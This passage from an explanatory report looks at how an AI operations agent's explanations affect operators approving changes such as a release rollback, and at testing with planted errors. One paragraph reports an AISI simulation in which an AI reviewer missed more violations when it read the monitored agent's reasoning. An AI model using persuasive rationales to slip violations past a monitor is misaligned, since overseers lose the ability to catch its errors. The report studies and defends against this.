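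The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. They also worked on Bansal's study, which supplies two of the 29 comparisons. A stronger test would have outsiders classify new explanations before anyone measured their effects. The maze experiments come closer to this, because the researchers directly varied how much effort checking took.

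Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes a solution quick to check even if it was slow to find. A path through a maze is an example. A valid path proves that the exit is reachable, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, since another route may exist. Likewise, an operator who finds a mistake in the agent's argument for a rollback has not shown that a rollback is wrong.

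An operations recommendation is rarely verifiable as a whole, but parts of it are:

| Claim | Quick check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors began after release 418 | An error graph with 14:02 marked | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Release 418 caused the errors | Error rates on servers running the new and old versions, if any still run the old one | Little, if both groups receive similar payments |
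| The migration is reversible | An attempt on a copy of the database | Whether the copy matches the live data |
| A rollback is the best response | None | Whether another fix would do less harm |

Most of the agent's rationale is about the first claim, which the operator could check at a glance. An explanation that helped with the second and third claims would be more useful, even if it were less fluent.

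### Whether faithfulness matters to the operator

Fok and Weld go further and call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to the quality of individual decisions. A person who has checked the path through the maze doesn't need to know how the AI found it. By the same reasoning, an operator who has verified every claim behind the rollback can ignore the engineer's chat message.

Fok and Weld's argument is persuasive when the operator can verify everything. But nobody can fully verify that a rollback is the best response, so the operator also has to decide how much weight to give the agent's opinion. If the agent blames release 418 only because the duty engineer did, the operator may mistake their agreement for two independent judgements. A faithful explanation would show that the agent was relying on the engineer's. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations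 may help people debug a system or predict how it will behave in new cases. Operators need to do both.

### Past cases, citations and written reasoning

Fok and Weld's table gives little support for explanation by example. In one image classification experiment, people and the AI together outperformed either alone when people saw the most similar known images, but also when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In another, the explanations included typical examples of a category, and people and the AI together did not outperform both alone. A similar image shows only that two cases look alike, as with releases 371 and 402. A table of the differences between the cases would give people more to check.

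The evidence for citations is better, at least for simple factual questions. Fok and Weld single out answers that come with a passage from a trusted source, since the passage alone can be enough to confirm the answer. Such a citation can help the operator even if the model didn't use the passage, as long as the passage supports the claim. It helps less with a judgement such as "a rollback is the safest first step", which no single passage can settle.

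Written rationales had mixed results. They did not help people and AI together do better than either alone at answering questions about long documents or predicting stock prices. Two of the five successful comparisons used interactive rationales, where people could exchange messages with a language model instead of reading a fixed argument. Letting operators ask an agent follow-up questions may therefore help, though its answers about its own reasons would still need testing.

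Fok and Weld's list ends in 2023 and includes no experiment in which an engineer decides whether to approve a change to a live system. Engineers know their systems far better than crowd workers know a maze, so they may find checks easier. But they also work under pressure, which makes every check more burdensome. A company can't tell from these studies which effect will be larger for its operators.

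*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. In an AISI simulation, an AI reviewer missed 51% of violations when it received the full reasoning as well as the actions, compared with 19% when it received only the actions. Exame (2026) attributes the simulation to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which does not give the sample size or explain the difference.

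One possible cause is a persuasive rationale; another is that the reviewer and the agent, both OpenAI models, shared blind spots. Exame notes that in other tests, reading the reasoning helped reviewers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. A sensible precaution is to have the reviewer record a verdict on the actions before it reads the reasoning, then explain any change of mind.

### Presenting a recommendation so that people can check it

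Operators should see the evidence before the agent's reasoning. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an explanation before forming their own view anchored on the AI's answer. For release 418, the screen could show the error graph, the release time and the unchecked migration first, with the agent's reasoning below. The operator could then notice that the graph is ambiguous before reading a confident account of it.

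A company could go further and make operators wait or record their own view before they see the recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that such measures reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but also on correct advice. While one payment in 25 is failing, any delay means more failed payments, so it makes sense to reserve this step for irreversible actions.

Each claim should link to its record in a way that saves the operator work, as the highlighted path did. For example, the link could open the log at 14:02 with the entry for release 418 highlighted, or show the error graph for the half hour around the release. If it only opens a log with 4,000 entries, the operator still has to search for the right one. The surrounding software, not the model, should create the links from the trace.

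The display should also make a failed check obvious. In one version of the maze explanation, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the part of the path beyond a wall blue so that the AI's error was easier to see. Similarly, an operations tool can compare the start of the errors with the release time and mark the claim in red if the errors came first. It can also list a result that would refute the recommendation, such as equally high error rates on servers that still run the old version. A specific check like this should help more than a paragraph of counterarguments, which in Bansal's experiment made people doubtful without making them significantly more accurate.

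The result with unmanned vehicles suggests telling operators what information the agent had, so that they can recognize what it lacked. If an operations agent lists "payment service metrics, deployment log, runbook", the operator can notice that it never looked at the bank's status page.

Google PAIR advises increasing automation when trust is high or the risk of error is low. The experiments are a reason to drop the trust condition, because people can trust an agent more without getting better at catching its mistakes.

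### Measuring performance on planted errors

A company can test whether its display works by giving operators some recommendations it knows are wrong. In ordinary work, it may never learn which approvals were mistakes, and wrong recommendations may be too rare to compare displays. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 30%, the company would need about 90 wrong recommendations for each display. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, collecting that many would take about 1,800 ordinary decisions per display.

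The planted cases should include different kinds of error, along with correct recommendations that a suspicious operator might reject:

| Planted case | What the operator could notice | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors began at 13:58, but the rationale says they followed the release | The graph contradicts the rationale | Reject |
| Errors have already returned to normal | The last reading is 20 minutes old | Check again |
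| The migration is irreversible | Nobody checked it | Call the database engineer |
| The evidence is strong, but the rationale is clumsy | Every claim matches its record | Approve |

The last case matters because a display that makes operators reject everything would score perfectly on the first three. The company should separately report the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept and the share of right ones they reject, then weight each by how much harm that kind of error does.

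Operators should know that the company runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. If an operator approves a test action, the software must stop it from reaching a live system. Decisions by the same operator are related, so the audit's correction for related items also applies to these tests.

People respond differently depending on how often the AI is wrong. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews in Bansal's study, 20% of the mazes and three in eight of the missions with the unmanned vehicles. People who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert. An operator whose agent is wrong once in 50 recommendations may stop checking, so a company that plants errors in one case out of five will probably overestimate how many its operators catch on an ordinary shift. The company can use frequent errors in a training exercise to compare displays, then plant a few in normal work to see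 how attentive operators remain.
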